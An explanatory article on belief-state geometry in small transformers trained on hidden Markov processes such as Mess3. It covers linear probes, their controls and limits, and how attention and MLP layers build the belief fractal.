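# Belief-State Geometry in Transformers and Whether Models Use It to Predict

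## Hidden Markov processes, belief states and the question of use

A belief state is the probability distribution that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of a process after seeing all its outputs so far. Plotted together, the belief states for all possible outputs form a shape called the belief-state geometry of the process. For some very small processes, this shape is a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers only to predict the next token of such a process and found a linear image of the shape inside them.

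A network that contains an image of the belief states might compute its predictions from that image, or it might compute them some other way and produce the image as a by-product. To find out which, researchers have to alter the image and check whether the predictions change to match. Small artificial processes suit these experiments well because researchers can calculate both the exact belief after any sequence and the exact prediction that belief implies.

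### Hidden Markov models and the Bayesian update

A hidden Markov model (HMM) has a finite set of states, a finite set of tokens, and one square matrix T^(x) for each token x. The entry in row i and column j of T^(x) is the probability that a process in state i both emits x and moves to state j. The sum of these matrices is the ordinary transition matrix T, in which every row sums to 1. An observer can see the tokens but not the states.

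Shai and colleagues' first example is the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit in a repeating cycle. It has one state for each step of the cycle. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees two 0s in a row can work out its current state, because the first 0 must have been the random bit and the second the start of a new cycle. The next bit must therefore be a 1.

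Bayes' rule does the same job for any HMM. Write the observer's belief as a row vector b, with one probability per state. After the token x the new belief is

b′ = bT^(x) / (bT^(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is just the sum of the entries of bT^(x). That sum is also the probability the observer had given to x beforehand. Before any token arrives, the sensible belief for a process that has been running for a long time is the stationary distribution, the share of time the process spends in each state over the long run. From then on the observer can throw each token away after using it. Two histories that lead to the same b lead to the same forecast for the entire future.

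With three states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle called the belief simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the closer a point is to a corner, the more probable that state is.

Papers differ on when the process emits a token. In the matrices above, it emits the token during the transition between states. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), which tests state abstractions in transformers, the current state emits a token before the transition. Under that convention, an experimenter must distinguish the belief about the current state before its token is seen from the belief afterwards, because a network predicting that token could have computed only the first. Confusing the two would mean comparing an altered network with the wrong target.

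### Mess3

Much of the experimental work uses Mess3, a family of three-state, three-token HMMs from *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017). The states are A, B and C, and the tokens are 0, 1 and 2. At each step the process first stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x or moves to each of the other two with probability x. (Tokens are also conventionally labelled x, but from here on a bare x means this parameter.) It then emits a token with probabilities that depend only on the resulting state. The most likely token is 0 from A, 1 from B and 2 from C. That token has probability α, and each of the other two has probability (1 − α)/2.

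So x governs how readily the state changes and α how clearly a token reveals it. Shai and colleagues chose x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. The process then stays put nine times in ten, and its token matches its state 85% of the time. For token 0 the matrix is:

| T^(0) | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| from B | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| from C | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

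The top left entry is 0.9 × 0.85, the chance of staying in A and emitting a 0. The matrices for tokens 1 and 2 look the same with the states relabelled.

By symmetry, the starting belief is one third for each state. Multiplying it by T^(0) gives a third of each column sum, and rescaling gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The update for each later token can be split into two steps. First, the observer allows for a possible change of state, which turns every probability p into 0.85p + 0.05 and moves the belief toward the centre of the triangle. (The 0.85 here is 1 − 3x, which equals α only because of the values chosen.) Then the observer multiplies each probability by the chance that its state would emit the token just seen, 0.85 for the matching state and 0.075 for the other two, and rescales.

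Allowing for a move changes the belief after one 0 to about (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). If the next token is another 0, reweighting gives (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). If it is a 1, reweighting gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), so B becomes the most likely state, but A keeps a substantial probability because of the earlier 0.

| Tokens seen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
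| 0, 0 | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0, 1 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.540 | 0.423 | 0.037 |

The last two rows end in the same token but favour different states, because one has an extra 0 earlier in its sequence. Even an endless run of 0s would not make state A certain, because the pull toward the centre and the push toward the corner balance when the probability of A is about 0.989.

### Where the fractal comes from

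Each token corresponds to a fixed map on the triangle that takes every old belief to a new one. Mess3 has three such maps, and an observer reaches each belief by applying some sequence of them to the starting belief. There are three reachable beliefs after one token, nine after two, and up to 59,049 after ten.

The map for token 0 sends the whole triangle to a smaller triangle toward corner A, with corners at about (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and (0.374, 0.033, 0.593). So after a 0, whatever came before, the observer gives A a probability of at least 0.374. The same holds for B after a 1 and for C after a 2. No belief formed after a token can therefore lie in the small central region where all three probabilities are below 0.374, which leaves a hole in the triangle. When the maps are applied again, each one copies the triangle and its hole into a different part of the simplex,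 which makes three smaller holes. Further rounds repeat this at every smaller scale. The copies are not exact, because the rescaling stretches some parts more than others, and where two copies overlap, points of one can fill holes in the other.

An iterated function system is a collection of maps applied repeatedly in random order, and its attractor is the set on which the points settle. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, analyse belief updating in these terms. They credit the statistician David Blackwell with showing in the 1950s that even simple-looking hidden Markov chains can require an observer to track uncountably many beliefs. The number of beliefs depends on whether the present state and the token together determine the next state. In the Zero-One-Random process they do, so an observer who has identified the current state can track it from then on, and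 there are few beliefs. In Mess3 any state can lead to any other with any token, so every step adds uncertainty.

The shape of the fractal depends on the parameters x and α. At x = 1/3 the next state no longer depends on the present one, so only the latest token matters and the fractal shrinks to three points. At α = 1/3 the tokens carry no information, so the belief stays at the centre of the triangle. For other values, Marzen and Crutchfield measured how densely the beliefs fill the triangle by counting how many small boxes it takes to cover them as the boxes shrink. This gives a dimension, which is 1 for a line and 2 for a filled triangle. For α = 0.6 they found a dimension of about 1.8 at x = 0.15 and about 1.9 at x = 0.05.

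Three matrices and Bayes' rule produce the fractal without any neural network. Marzen and Crutchfield plotted it seven years before Shai and colleagues looked for it in a transformer. If an experimenter labels each token sequence with its exact belief, the labels already contain the fractal, and any map from a network's activations that fits those labels well will reproduce it. The fractal's appearance is evidence that the activations contain enough information to determine the belief in fine detail, but it doesn't show how the network produces its output.

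### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and, at each position, gives probabilities for the next token. It starts with a vector for each token, combined with information about the token's position. This vector is the initial state of the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. The Mess3 network of Shai and colleagues has four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers at each position.

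Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write a layer as two additions to the residual stream h:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. For each position d, it computes a weight for every position s up to and including d. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and they depend on how well a "query" vector computed at d matches a "key" vector computed at s. Attention then takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, applies a learned linear transformation, and adds the result to the stream at d. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

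After the last layer, a LayerNorm centres the vector and scales it to a standard size. The unembedding, a linear map, turns the result into one score per token, called a logit. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them to give the probabilities.

### Probes, by-products and interventions

To look for beliefs in the residual stream, a researcher runs many sequences through the network, records the activation vector a for each, and calculates the true belief b. A linear probe is a matrix W and an offset c chosen to make Wa + c as close as possible to b, usually in squared error over all sequences. If the error is small, the belief is decodable from the activations. The probe is kept linear because a more powerful one might compute the belief on its own from token information left in the activations, and its success would then reveal little about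 the network.

Even a perfect linear probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe recovers. For example, a network's last activation might consist of two numbers, with the output layer computing its answer from the first and multiplying the second by zero. If the second number is the count of tokens so far, a probe can recover the count without error, but changing that number would not affect the answer.

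Real networks have such leftovers too. For *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image transformer to count black shapes on a grid. In its final layers, probes could read the total count from the patches that contained a shape, with over 90% accuracy. But replacing the activations at those patches with ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer, which by that depth depended on a separate summary token. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, yet replacing the activation of a single shape could flip the answer from 1 to 2. This is one model on a toy task, but it shows that probe accuracy can be high where the activations don't affect the answer and low where they do.

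Some processes have an elaborate belief geometry that doesn't help predict them. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a two-state HMM whose beliefs form a Cantor set, an infinite set of disconnected points on a line. Its output is a sequence of fair coin flips, so every belief gives the same forecast. The beliefs of another of their HMMs form an exact Sierpinski triangle, a fractal of nested triangles, but each of its three tokens has probability one third whatever the belief. A network could predict either process optimally without tracking beliefs.

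Researchers who study probes have long worried that a model may not use the information a probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work largely assumed that models do use it, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for other methods to check. The usual check is an intervention, in which researchers change an activation partway through the computation and compare the network's output with the original. They can steer the model by adding a vector that should shift the belief by a known amount, swap in all or part of the activation from another input, using the probe's directions to select the part, or remove the part of the activation along those directions.

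Interventions can mislead as well. If removing information leaves the output unchanged, the network may still have been using it, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy elsewhere can replace the one removed. An edit that pushes the activations to values they never take in normal running may also trigger computations that the network otherwise never performs.

### Four claims

The statement that a transformer "represents" belief states can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

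1. *The belief is decodable.* A linear probe recovers it from the activations with small error, preferably on sequences that played no part in fitting the probe.

2. *Training put it there.* The tokens seen so far determine the belief, and even a network with random weights passes some trace of its tokens along. Part of a probe's success may therefore owe nothing to learning. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network, or to one at several stages of training, gives a baseline. So does fitting it to scrambled labels, which measures how much a probe can extract by sheer flexibility.

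3. *The output depends on it.* If someone edits the activation so that it stands for a different belief, the next-token probabilities should become those that the HMM assigns to that belief. A mere change is not enough, since a large enough push in almost any direction would disturb the output somehow. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, call a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that edits along its directions shift the output as the ground truth predicts, and a direction causally inert if edits along it hardly move the output at all. They also note that Shai and colleagues did not put the directions they had found to a causal test.

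4. *Later belief updates depend on it.* Bayes' rule is recursive: it makes the new belief out of the old one and a single token. A transformer processes all positions of its input in parallel, and Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, take the tension between the two as their starting point. The network could assemble the belief at each position afresh from the earlier tokens and never consult the belief it had formed one step before. Shai and colleagues say plainly that they did not test whether the network uses its belief states for updating.

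The architecture already rules out part of that last claim. Attention in a given layer reads the vectors that entered that layer at earlier positions. The final layer's output goes only to the unembedding at its own position, so a belief that forms only there can influence the next prediction but not any later update. To test whether updates build on earlier beliefs, an experimenter has to edit a lower layer at one position and measure the effect at later positions.

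## How belief geometry is found in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues found the Mess3 fractal by fitting a linear probe to their transformer's final activations.

### The Mess3 experiment

The transformer is much smaller than typical language models. Each of its four layers has one attention head and an MLP with 256 hidden units, and it reads at most ten tokens. Training lasted a million epochs, using fresh batches of 64 sequences sampled from the HMM.

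After training, the team ran all 88,572 possible inputs through the network. For each input, they recorded the residual stream activation a at the last token, after the fourth layer and before the final LayerNorm, and paired it with the exact belief b.

Next they fitted the probe Wa + c by ordinary least squares (OLS), where W has 3 rows and 64 columns and c has 3 entries. The entries of each true belief sum to 1, and least squares preserves this sum in the fitted beliefs. The fitted beliefs therefore lie in the plane of the triangle, although they can fall outside its edges. The fit gives a two-dimensional view of the 64-dimensional activations.

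The team plotted each input as a dot at Wa + c and coloured it by its true belief, with the probabilities of the three states setting the amounts of red, green and blue. The dots reproduce the fractal, including its holes. The colours also vary across the triangle as expected, so the inputs sit at the right places within the fractal.

The mean squared error is 0.0004, and its square root is 0.02, so a typical dot lies roughly 0.02 from its correct position in a triangle where each probability runs from 0 to 1. This error is small, but the fractal has finer detail. For example, an observer who has seen two 0s gives state A a probability of 0.975, and a third 0 raises it only to 0.988, a change smaller than the typical error. The plot is therefore better evidence for the coarse levels of the fractal than for the finest ones.

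### What the controls rule out

Shai and colleagues checked whether the regression could produce the fractal by itself, since it can choose among many two-dimensional views of the 64-dimensional activations. They shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so that the labels as a set still formed the same fractal but each activation was unrelated to its own label. The regression then sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. Least squares should do this when the activations contain no information about the labels, because the best constant guess is the average belief. The regression therefore can't produce the fractal by itself.

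The shuffle test is easy to pass because it breaks every link between label and input. A probe that could recover only the last two or three tokens would also pass, since those tokens contain a good deal of information about the belief.

To check for overfitting, the team fitted the map to a random 20% of the inputs and measured its error on the other 80%, repeating this 1,000 times. The error was similar to that of the full fit. This is unsurprising, because there were thousands of inputs to fit the map's 195 adjustable numbers.

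This split tests only the probe, because the network had probably met most of the "held-out" inputs during its own training, which drew at least 64 million ten-token sequences from only 59,049 possible ones. *Towards Understanding the Representation of Belief State Geometry in Transformers*, an independent replication from 2025, used training sequences of 100 tokens. There are about 5 × 10^47 such sequences, far too many to memorise. The fractal still appeared in the final layer of a three-layer transformer. On 1,000 prompts, the network's loss (the average negative log-probability it gave to the correct next token) was close to that of an ideal Bayesian predictor.

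To test whether training produced the geometry, Shai and colleagues repeated their regression at several checkpoints. The fractal lacked detail early in training and gradually sharpened as the error fell. Neither the architecture nor the random starting weights can therefore account for the final fractal. Later work, including *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, explicitly compares trained networks with an untrained one.

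The team also found that the probe's error fell as the network's loss approached its theoretical minimum, both for Mess3 and for RRXOR, a process whose geometry they could recover only by combining several layers. This is weaker evidence than it may look, because much of what changes in a network as its loss falls will correlate with the loss whether or not it helps the network predict.

The last control tested whether the geometry survives the final LayerNorm, which rescales each activation by its own factor and could therefore make a linear map fit worse. The map's error was 0.0004 when the team fitted it before the LayerNorm and 0.0003 when they fitted it after. The geometry is therefore present in the vectors that the unembedding turns into logits.

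None of these controls changes an activation. The team first announced the result in a forum post in April 2024, and a reader asked whether setting the residual stream to the point for a different belief would make the network predict the next token according to that belief. Adam Shai replied that the team hadn't tried it but wanted to. The paper that followed did not test this.

### Whether the fractal is a surprise

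Other readers of the post doubted that the result showed anything new. They argued that predicting an HMM's output as well as possible requires the probabilities of the hidden states given the tokens so far, so a network that predicts well must contain those probabilities in some form. Plotting them would then produce the fractal. Some saw this as a consequence of the good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics which holds, roughly, that the best controller of a system must be a model of that system.

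In the post, Shai and colleagues called the result surprising because belief states are not next-token probabilities. In their Zero-One-Random example, several beliefs give the same next-token prediction, so a network that stored only that prediction would lose the differences between them. This argument is sound for Zero-One-Random but doesn't apply to Mess3.

The 2025 replication works out why. In Mess3 the next-token probabilities are bS, where S is a 3 × 3 matrix containing the chance of each token from each current state. Its determinant is

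det S = (3α − 1)²(1 − 3x)² / 4

which is zero only if α or x equals one third. For any other values S has an inverse, and multiplying the next-token probabilities by that inverse gives back the belief. With x = 0.05 and α = 0.85 the relation is very simple. If b_i is the probability of the state that token i matches, then

P(next token is i) ≈ 0.114 + 0.659 b_i

The next-token predictions thus form the same fractal as the beliefs, shrunk by about a third toward the centre of the triangle. Any network that outputs the right probabilities for Mess3 must have activations that determine the belief, right up to the final layer. So in the original experiment, a probe on Mess3 cannot distinguish a network that represents the hidden states from one that represents only its forecast of the next token.

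The objection does not explain why the encoding should be *linear*. A network could hold the same information in a form that no linear probe would recover. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built for RRXOR in June 2024, setting the weights by hand. It predicts the process perfectly, but its belief geometry is not linear in its activations. They therefore call the linear encoding in trained networks a "non-trivial empirical finding". At least one objector granted that the linearity was new.

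The output layer doesn't force a linear encoding of Mess3 beliefs either. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a perfect network's logits must equal the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, up to a shared constant. The logits are linear in the normalised final activation, so that activation must encode the log-probabilities linearly, whereas beliefs are linear in the probabilities themselves.

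The linear map (with an offset) from log-probabilities to beliefs that is exactly right at the three corners of the triangle is noticeably wrong between them. For a belief split evenly between A and B, it returns about 0.57 for each and −0.14 for C, instead of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A least-squares fit would spread such errors around without removing them. If a probe on the whole activation does better than a probe on the logits alone, it must be using something in the activation that the logits don't contain.

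### Recurrent networks and stranger processes

The objection carries more weight for recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and updates a single state vector after each one, so that vector must carry anything from the past that the network will need later. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem from computational mechanics, the theory of optimal prediction that their work builds on. It implies that a recurrent network that predicts the next token as well as possible must keep in its state all the information from the past that helps predict the entire future. They describe the implication as much less obvious for transformers, which can look back at earlier positions.

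Recurrent networks also represent the geometry linearly. Keenan Pepper found this in 2024 for the processes that Shai and colleagues had used. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with learned gates that control what its state retains. They fitted a linear map with an offset to the activations of all layers together and recovered the Mess3 fractal from both architectures. Fits to randomly initialised networks had high errors.

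They also addressed which beliefs a network should represent, a question that was not the focus of the Mess3 experiment. Infinitely many HMMs, each with its own hidden states, can generate exactly the same sequences, so the training data cannot show which one the experimenter used. Shai and colleagues had proposed that a network should learn beliefs over the hidden states of a minimal generator, the most compact description of the process.

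The Bloch Walk, one of the processes in the 2025 study, challenges this proposal because no finite HMM can generate it. It can be described compactly by a generalised HMM instead. After each token, an ideal observer still updates a short vector, here with three entries, by multiplying it by that token's matrix and rescaling, but the entries need not be probabilities. The observer's possible states lie in a disc, a slice through the sphere that physicists use to picture the state of a quantum bit. The tokens and networks themselves are ordinary, not quantum.

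Riechers and colleagues compared how well the activations fit this disc with how well they fit the best ordinary HMM that remembers three tokens. They report that the networks adopt the compact geometry. This test is stricter than the comparison with shuffled labels, because the alternative target also depends on the recent tokens.

### Several hidden processes at once

A single Mess3 process needs only two dimensions for its beliefs. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full belief simplex to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress it to represent it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studies one form of compression using five processes run in parallel, three Mess3 and two Bloch Walks. At each step every process emits a sub-token, and the five sub-tokens together determine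 one of 432 visible tokens (3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4). The transformer receives only the combined token, with no indication that it has five parts.

An observer could store beliefs about these five processes in two ways. A joint code has an entry for every combination of hidden states. Each process has a three-dimensional description, so there are 3^5 = 243 entries, which span 242 dimensions because they must add up to 1. A factored code keeps a separate belief for each process, which takes two dimensions per process, or 10 in total. The factored code loses no information if the processes are independent. For example, if the observer gives one Mess3 process a 0.8 chance of being in state A and another a 0.5 chance, the chance that both are in A is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

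A linear probe for the separate beliefs cannot distinguish a joint code from a factored one. It can read each belief directly from a factored code, and it can compute the belief about one process from a joint code by summing the entries for all combinations of the others, which is a linear operation. Regression accurately recovered all five geometries from the trained network, but it could have done so with either code.

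To decide between them, the team counted dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most, and measures how much of the total variance lies along each. They counted how many of these directions it takes to cover 95% of the variance:

| | Dimensions in total | Dimensions for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Joint code, predicted | 242 | 135 |
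| Factored code, predicted | 10 | 10 |
| Transformer before training | 120 | about 100 |
| Transformer after training | 120 | 11 |

The main network's residual stream has only 120 numbers per position, too few for a joint code, but networks with 480 gave similar results. A shortage of space therefore doesn't explain why the networks learn a factored code rather than a joint one.

The five beliefs also occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. To find the subspace for one process, the team varied its sub-token, held the other four fixed and applied principal component analysis to the resulting activations. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while the activations from all five procedures combined needed 12. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces were exactly perpendicular, and before training the sum was far larger than the combined dimension. The overlap between processes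 fell mainly in the first two components of each subspace, which matches the two dimensions needed to represent each belief.

The belief geometry makes up most of the variation in this network's residual stream. About eleven directions hold 95% of the variance, close to the ten that the separate beliefs require. A successful probe alone could not show this, because a regression can put large weights on a faint signal and decode a belief from directions along which the activations hardly vary.

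Even so, activations can vary widely along a direction that has little effect on the output. The unembedding could give small weights to a high-variance direction and large weights to a low-variance one, and the predictions would then depend mostly on the low-variance direction. The 2026 experiments also share the ambiguity of Mess3, because each process's belief corresponds one to one with the probabilities of its next sub-token. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues note this and limit their claim to the geometry.

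One experiment, which replaced each visible token with a random one with probability ε, complicates the argument that any good predictor must contain the ideal observer's beliefs. An observer can't be sure whether a token is genuine, and a genuine token is informative about all five processes while a random one is informative about none. This makes the beliefs about the processes depend on one another, so a factored code discards information that would improve the predictions. For every ε tested, the activations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps and expanded only later. At ε = 0.2, they stayed close to ten dimensions. A network can evidently represent a simplified version of the ideal belief for part of its training, and perhaps all of it.

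The team repeated the work with LSTMs and simple recurrent networks and partly reproduced the results. All of these networks contained linear maps to the five geometries, and their variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. In narrow simple recurrent networks, ten components covered 95% of the variance, as in the transformers. In wider ones, the variance fell off more gradually, without a clear break at ten.

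In the transformer, the factoring is already visible in the token vectors, before any attention or MLP layer has acted. After training, the vectors for the 432 tokens vary along only about 12 directions. Keeping the sub-tokens apart takes 12, with two for each three-token process and three for each four-token process. The model therefore starts separating the five processes using the current token alone, but the beliefs also depend on earlier tokens, which only attention can bring in.

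## How attention and MLP layers build the geometry

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski and colleagues derived a formula for belief updating under this constraint and compared it with the weights and activations of transformers trained on Mess3.

The team mostly analyzed single-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream, one or two attention heads, and an MLP with 256 hidden units. Each head has its own queries, keys and linear transformation, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads to the residual stream. They trained a separate model on about 15 million tokens for each choice of x and α, and recorded its activations for every sequence of up to ten tokens.

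### One correction per token

Before the first attention layer, the vector at position s encodes only the token at s and its position. An attention head transforms this vector linearly into a value vector, so the value vector can't depend on any other token. If the attention weights depend only on position, each past token makes the same contribution to the head's output whatever the other tokens are.

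The exact update doesn't have this form, because the effect of a token depends on the belief it meets. The constrained update of Piotrowski and colleagues replaces it with a sum. For each past token, it takes the amount by which that token would shift the belief about the current state if the observer had seen nothing else. It adds all these shifts to the stationary belief π:

r = π + Σ_s [Pr(current state | token at s) − π]

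In Mess3 the shifts are simple. An observer who has seen only a 0, just now, gives the three states probabilities (α, β, β), where β = (1 − α)/2. The correction is therefore (α, β, β) − π, with π = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the 0 came earlier, the state has had time to change. Each step turns a probability p into (1 − 3x)p + x, which multiplies its distance from one third by 1 − 3x. So if c_n is the full correction for the token n steps back, the constrained belief is

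r = π + c_0 + (1 − 3x)c_1 + (1 − 3x)²c_2 + …

The factor 1 − 3x is the only eigenvalue of the transition matrix T apart from 1. For other HMMs, the general formula has a separate fading term for each eigenvalue. (This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text normalises the token matrices differently, which for Mess3 multiplies every correction by the same constant and leaves the shape of the result unchanged.)

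### A worked sequence

One example is the token sequence 0, 0, 1 with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, one of the settings Piotrowski and colleagues studied. The factor per step is 0.55.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Latest token, 1 (factor 1) | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
| Middle token, 0 (factor 0.55) | +0.147 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| First token, 0 (factor 0.3025) | +0.081 | −0.040 | −0.040 |
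| Constrained belief | 0.427 | 0.486 | 0.086 |
| Exact belief | 0.383 | 0.463 | 0.154 |

B is the most probable state and A the second most probable in both beliefs, but in the constrained belief C has little more than half its correct probability. Most of the error comes from the last token. States A and C are equally unlikely to emit a 1, so Bayes' rule scales both down by the same ratio. This lowers A, which had the higher probability, by 0.171 and C by 0.069. The sum instead lowers each by 0.133.

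The errors grow when tokens are more informative and states last longer. With Shai and colleagues' values, x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the same three tokens give a constrained belief of (0.887, 0.444, −0.331), while the exact belief is (0.540, 0.423, 0.037). The constrained belief isn't a probability distribution because it has a negative entry. A residual stream can hold negative numbers, but a later step then has more to correct.

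Chang and Mehta (2025) prove in *Dual Filter*, a mathematical treatment of prediction in HMMs, that a weighted sum over past tokens can give the exact belief if the weights can depend on earlier tokens. With fixed weights, the sum is only a linear predictor. A head whose weights ignore the tokens therefore needs a nonlinear step after it to give the exact belief, and in a one-layer transformer that step is the MLP.

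The constrained sum is nearly useless for some processes. RRXOR emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An earlier bit on its own gives no information about the current state, so every correction except the one for the latest token is zero. A transformer has to combine tokens in some other way to predict this process. Mess3 suits the constrained update because each of its tokens is informative on its own.

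### The intermediate fractal

Each new token multiplies the constrained belief's displacement from the centre by 1 − 3x and then adds one of three fixed corrections. The three resulting maps resemble those that produce the belief geometry but are simpler. Each shrinks the whole figure by the same factor and shifts it toward a corner, so the copies are exact, unlike those in the belief geometry. At x = 1/6, where the factor is one half, the points form a Sierpinski triangle. At x = 0.15 the copies overlap slightly, and at x = 0.05 they overlap so much that long sequences would fill a solid triangle.

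The account therefore predicts one fractal after attention and another after the MLP, and Piotrowski and colleagues found both. For α between about 0.2 and 0.6, the activations after attention closely match the constrained beliefs, and the activations after the MLP match the exact ones. Outside that range, the intermediate activations gradually drift from the formula, although the overall structure stays similar. The original fractal came from α = 0.85, well outside the range. Simplex (2025), the research organisation of Shai and Riechers, says in its July progress report that the intermediate activations match well, "though not perfectly".

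The limits may arise because the formula assigns some states negative probabilities when α is too small or too large. It then approximates the belief less well, so training is less likely to produce it. The constrained belief stays inside the triangle for all sequences only if α is between about 0.18 and 0.63 at x = 0.15, or between about 0.13 and 0.58 at x = 0.5.

The team produced these pictures by principal component analysis, sometimes rotating the axes slightly to line them up with the theory. This method never sees the true beliefs, so it avoids a weakness of the linear probe, whose labels already contain the fractal. It also shows that the geometry is a prominent part of the activations:

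| Setting | After attention: first two components | After attention: first three | After MLP: first two | After MLP: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.15, α = 0.2 | 88% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| x = 0.15, α = 0.6 | 89% | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| x = 0.5, α = 0.2 | 85% | 92% | 86% | 97% |
| x = 0.5, α = 0.6 | 80% | 89% | 71% | 89% |

A few components hold most of the variance, but a belief in Mess3 has only two dimensions, and the top two components don't always reproduce the triangle cleanly. Mess3's three states are symmetric, so an undistorted triangle would contribute two components with equal variance. After attention at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the top two are nearly equal, at 46% and 42% of the total variance. After the MLP, the first three hold 49%, 27% and 21%. At α = 0.2, the first holds 96%. Either the network stretches the triangle strongly in one direction, or its largest component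 encodes something else.

High variance doesn't establish use either, although Emneby and colleagues later found that the directions that steer a Mess3 model's output are high-variance ones.

### Attention weights and value vectors

The formula also constrains the weights that produce the intermediate fractal. If a head implements it, the attention to a token should be multiplied by 1 − 3x for each additional step back, regardless of which tokens are involved. Value vectors for the same token should point in the same direction, and the vectors for the three tokens should point toward the three corners of a triangle. The trained models show all of these patterns, and their attention weights are nearly independent of the tokens.

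The decay rate is informative because a different rate would make the sum more accurate. Neighbouring tokens often come from the same state, so their evidence partly overlaps, but the constrained update counts each token's evidence in full. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the weights that minimise the sum's squared error would shrink by a factor of about 0.47 per step in long sequences, whereas the measured weights closely follow the predicted 0.55. The sum need not be as accurate as possible because an MLP still has to process it, but Piotrowski and colleagues leave open why gradient descent settles on this solution.

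A less obvious prediction is that value vectors should be shorter where they receive more attention. Attention weights at each position must add up to 1, while the factors in the constrained update don't. The network can compensate for a larger attention weight with a shorter value vector, because only the product of the two matters. In the trained models, the second position gives the first token unusually high attention, and the value vectors at the first position are shorter, as predicted.

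The current token reaches the residual stream through its own embedding (the vector that enters the layer) and through the head's attention to its own position. These two contributions should add up to one full correction, so the attention weights determine what the embedding should be. The model's embeddings match this prediction from the third position onward. At the first two positions, they lie along the predicted line but point the opposite way, and Piotrowski and colleagues say they don't understand why. This mismatch directly affects the sum only at those two positions, because later positions receive value vectors from the first two, and those vectors do match.

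These predictions depend partly on measurement, because the formulas for the value vectors and embeddings take some of the measured attention weights as inputs. The team also noticed the decay in trained models before assuming that attention implements the constrained update, so the theory was built partly to fit the decay. The relations between attention, value vectors and embeddings followed from that assumption, and the measurements could have contradicted them.

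### When one head is not enough

When x is above one third, the process is less likely to stay in its current state than to move to any particular other state. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so the corrections alternate in sign with each step back. A 0 as the latest token is evidence that the process is now in state A, but a 0 one step earlier is evidence against it. At x = 0.5 and α = 0.6, a 0 changes the probability of A by +0.267 if it is the latest token, −0.133 if it came one step earlier and +0.067 if it came two steps earlier.

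A single head can't produce this pattern, because it uses the same value vector for a token at every position that receives it, and attention weights are never negative. Each token therefore shifts the representations at the next two positions in the same direction, but the formula requires opposite directions. Two heads can produce the pattern if their value vectors point in opposite directions and one head attends to tokens at even distances while the other attends to tokens at odd distances.

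Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-head and two-head models and measured the KL divergence between their predictions and the optimal ones. With x above one third, the one-head models predicted worse, and at x = 0.5 their final geometry was visibly wrong. Adding a second head brought the geometry close to the correct one. The two heads had opposed value vectors, and their combined effect oscillated with distance, as the formula predicts. Models with one layer and two heads predicted well at every setting the team tried.

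A second attention head adds general capacity, so an improvement alone would be weak evidence for the theory. The evidence is stronger because one head is enough to produce the right geometry at x = 0.15, and the theory predicts the value of x at which one head should stop being enough. The corrected geometry with two heads adds less evidence, because any model that predicts Mess3 better must also contain a more accurate belief in some form.

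### What the MLP has to do

The MLP has to turn the sum it receives into the belief, because it can't get any more information about earlier tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues describe its effect as a continuous warp that stretches some regions and compresses others while preserving the figure's topology. They don't explain how the MLP's hidden units produce this warp.

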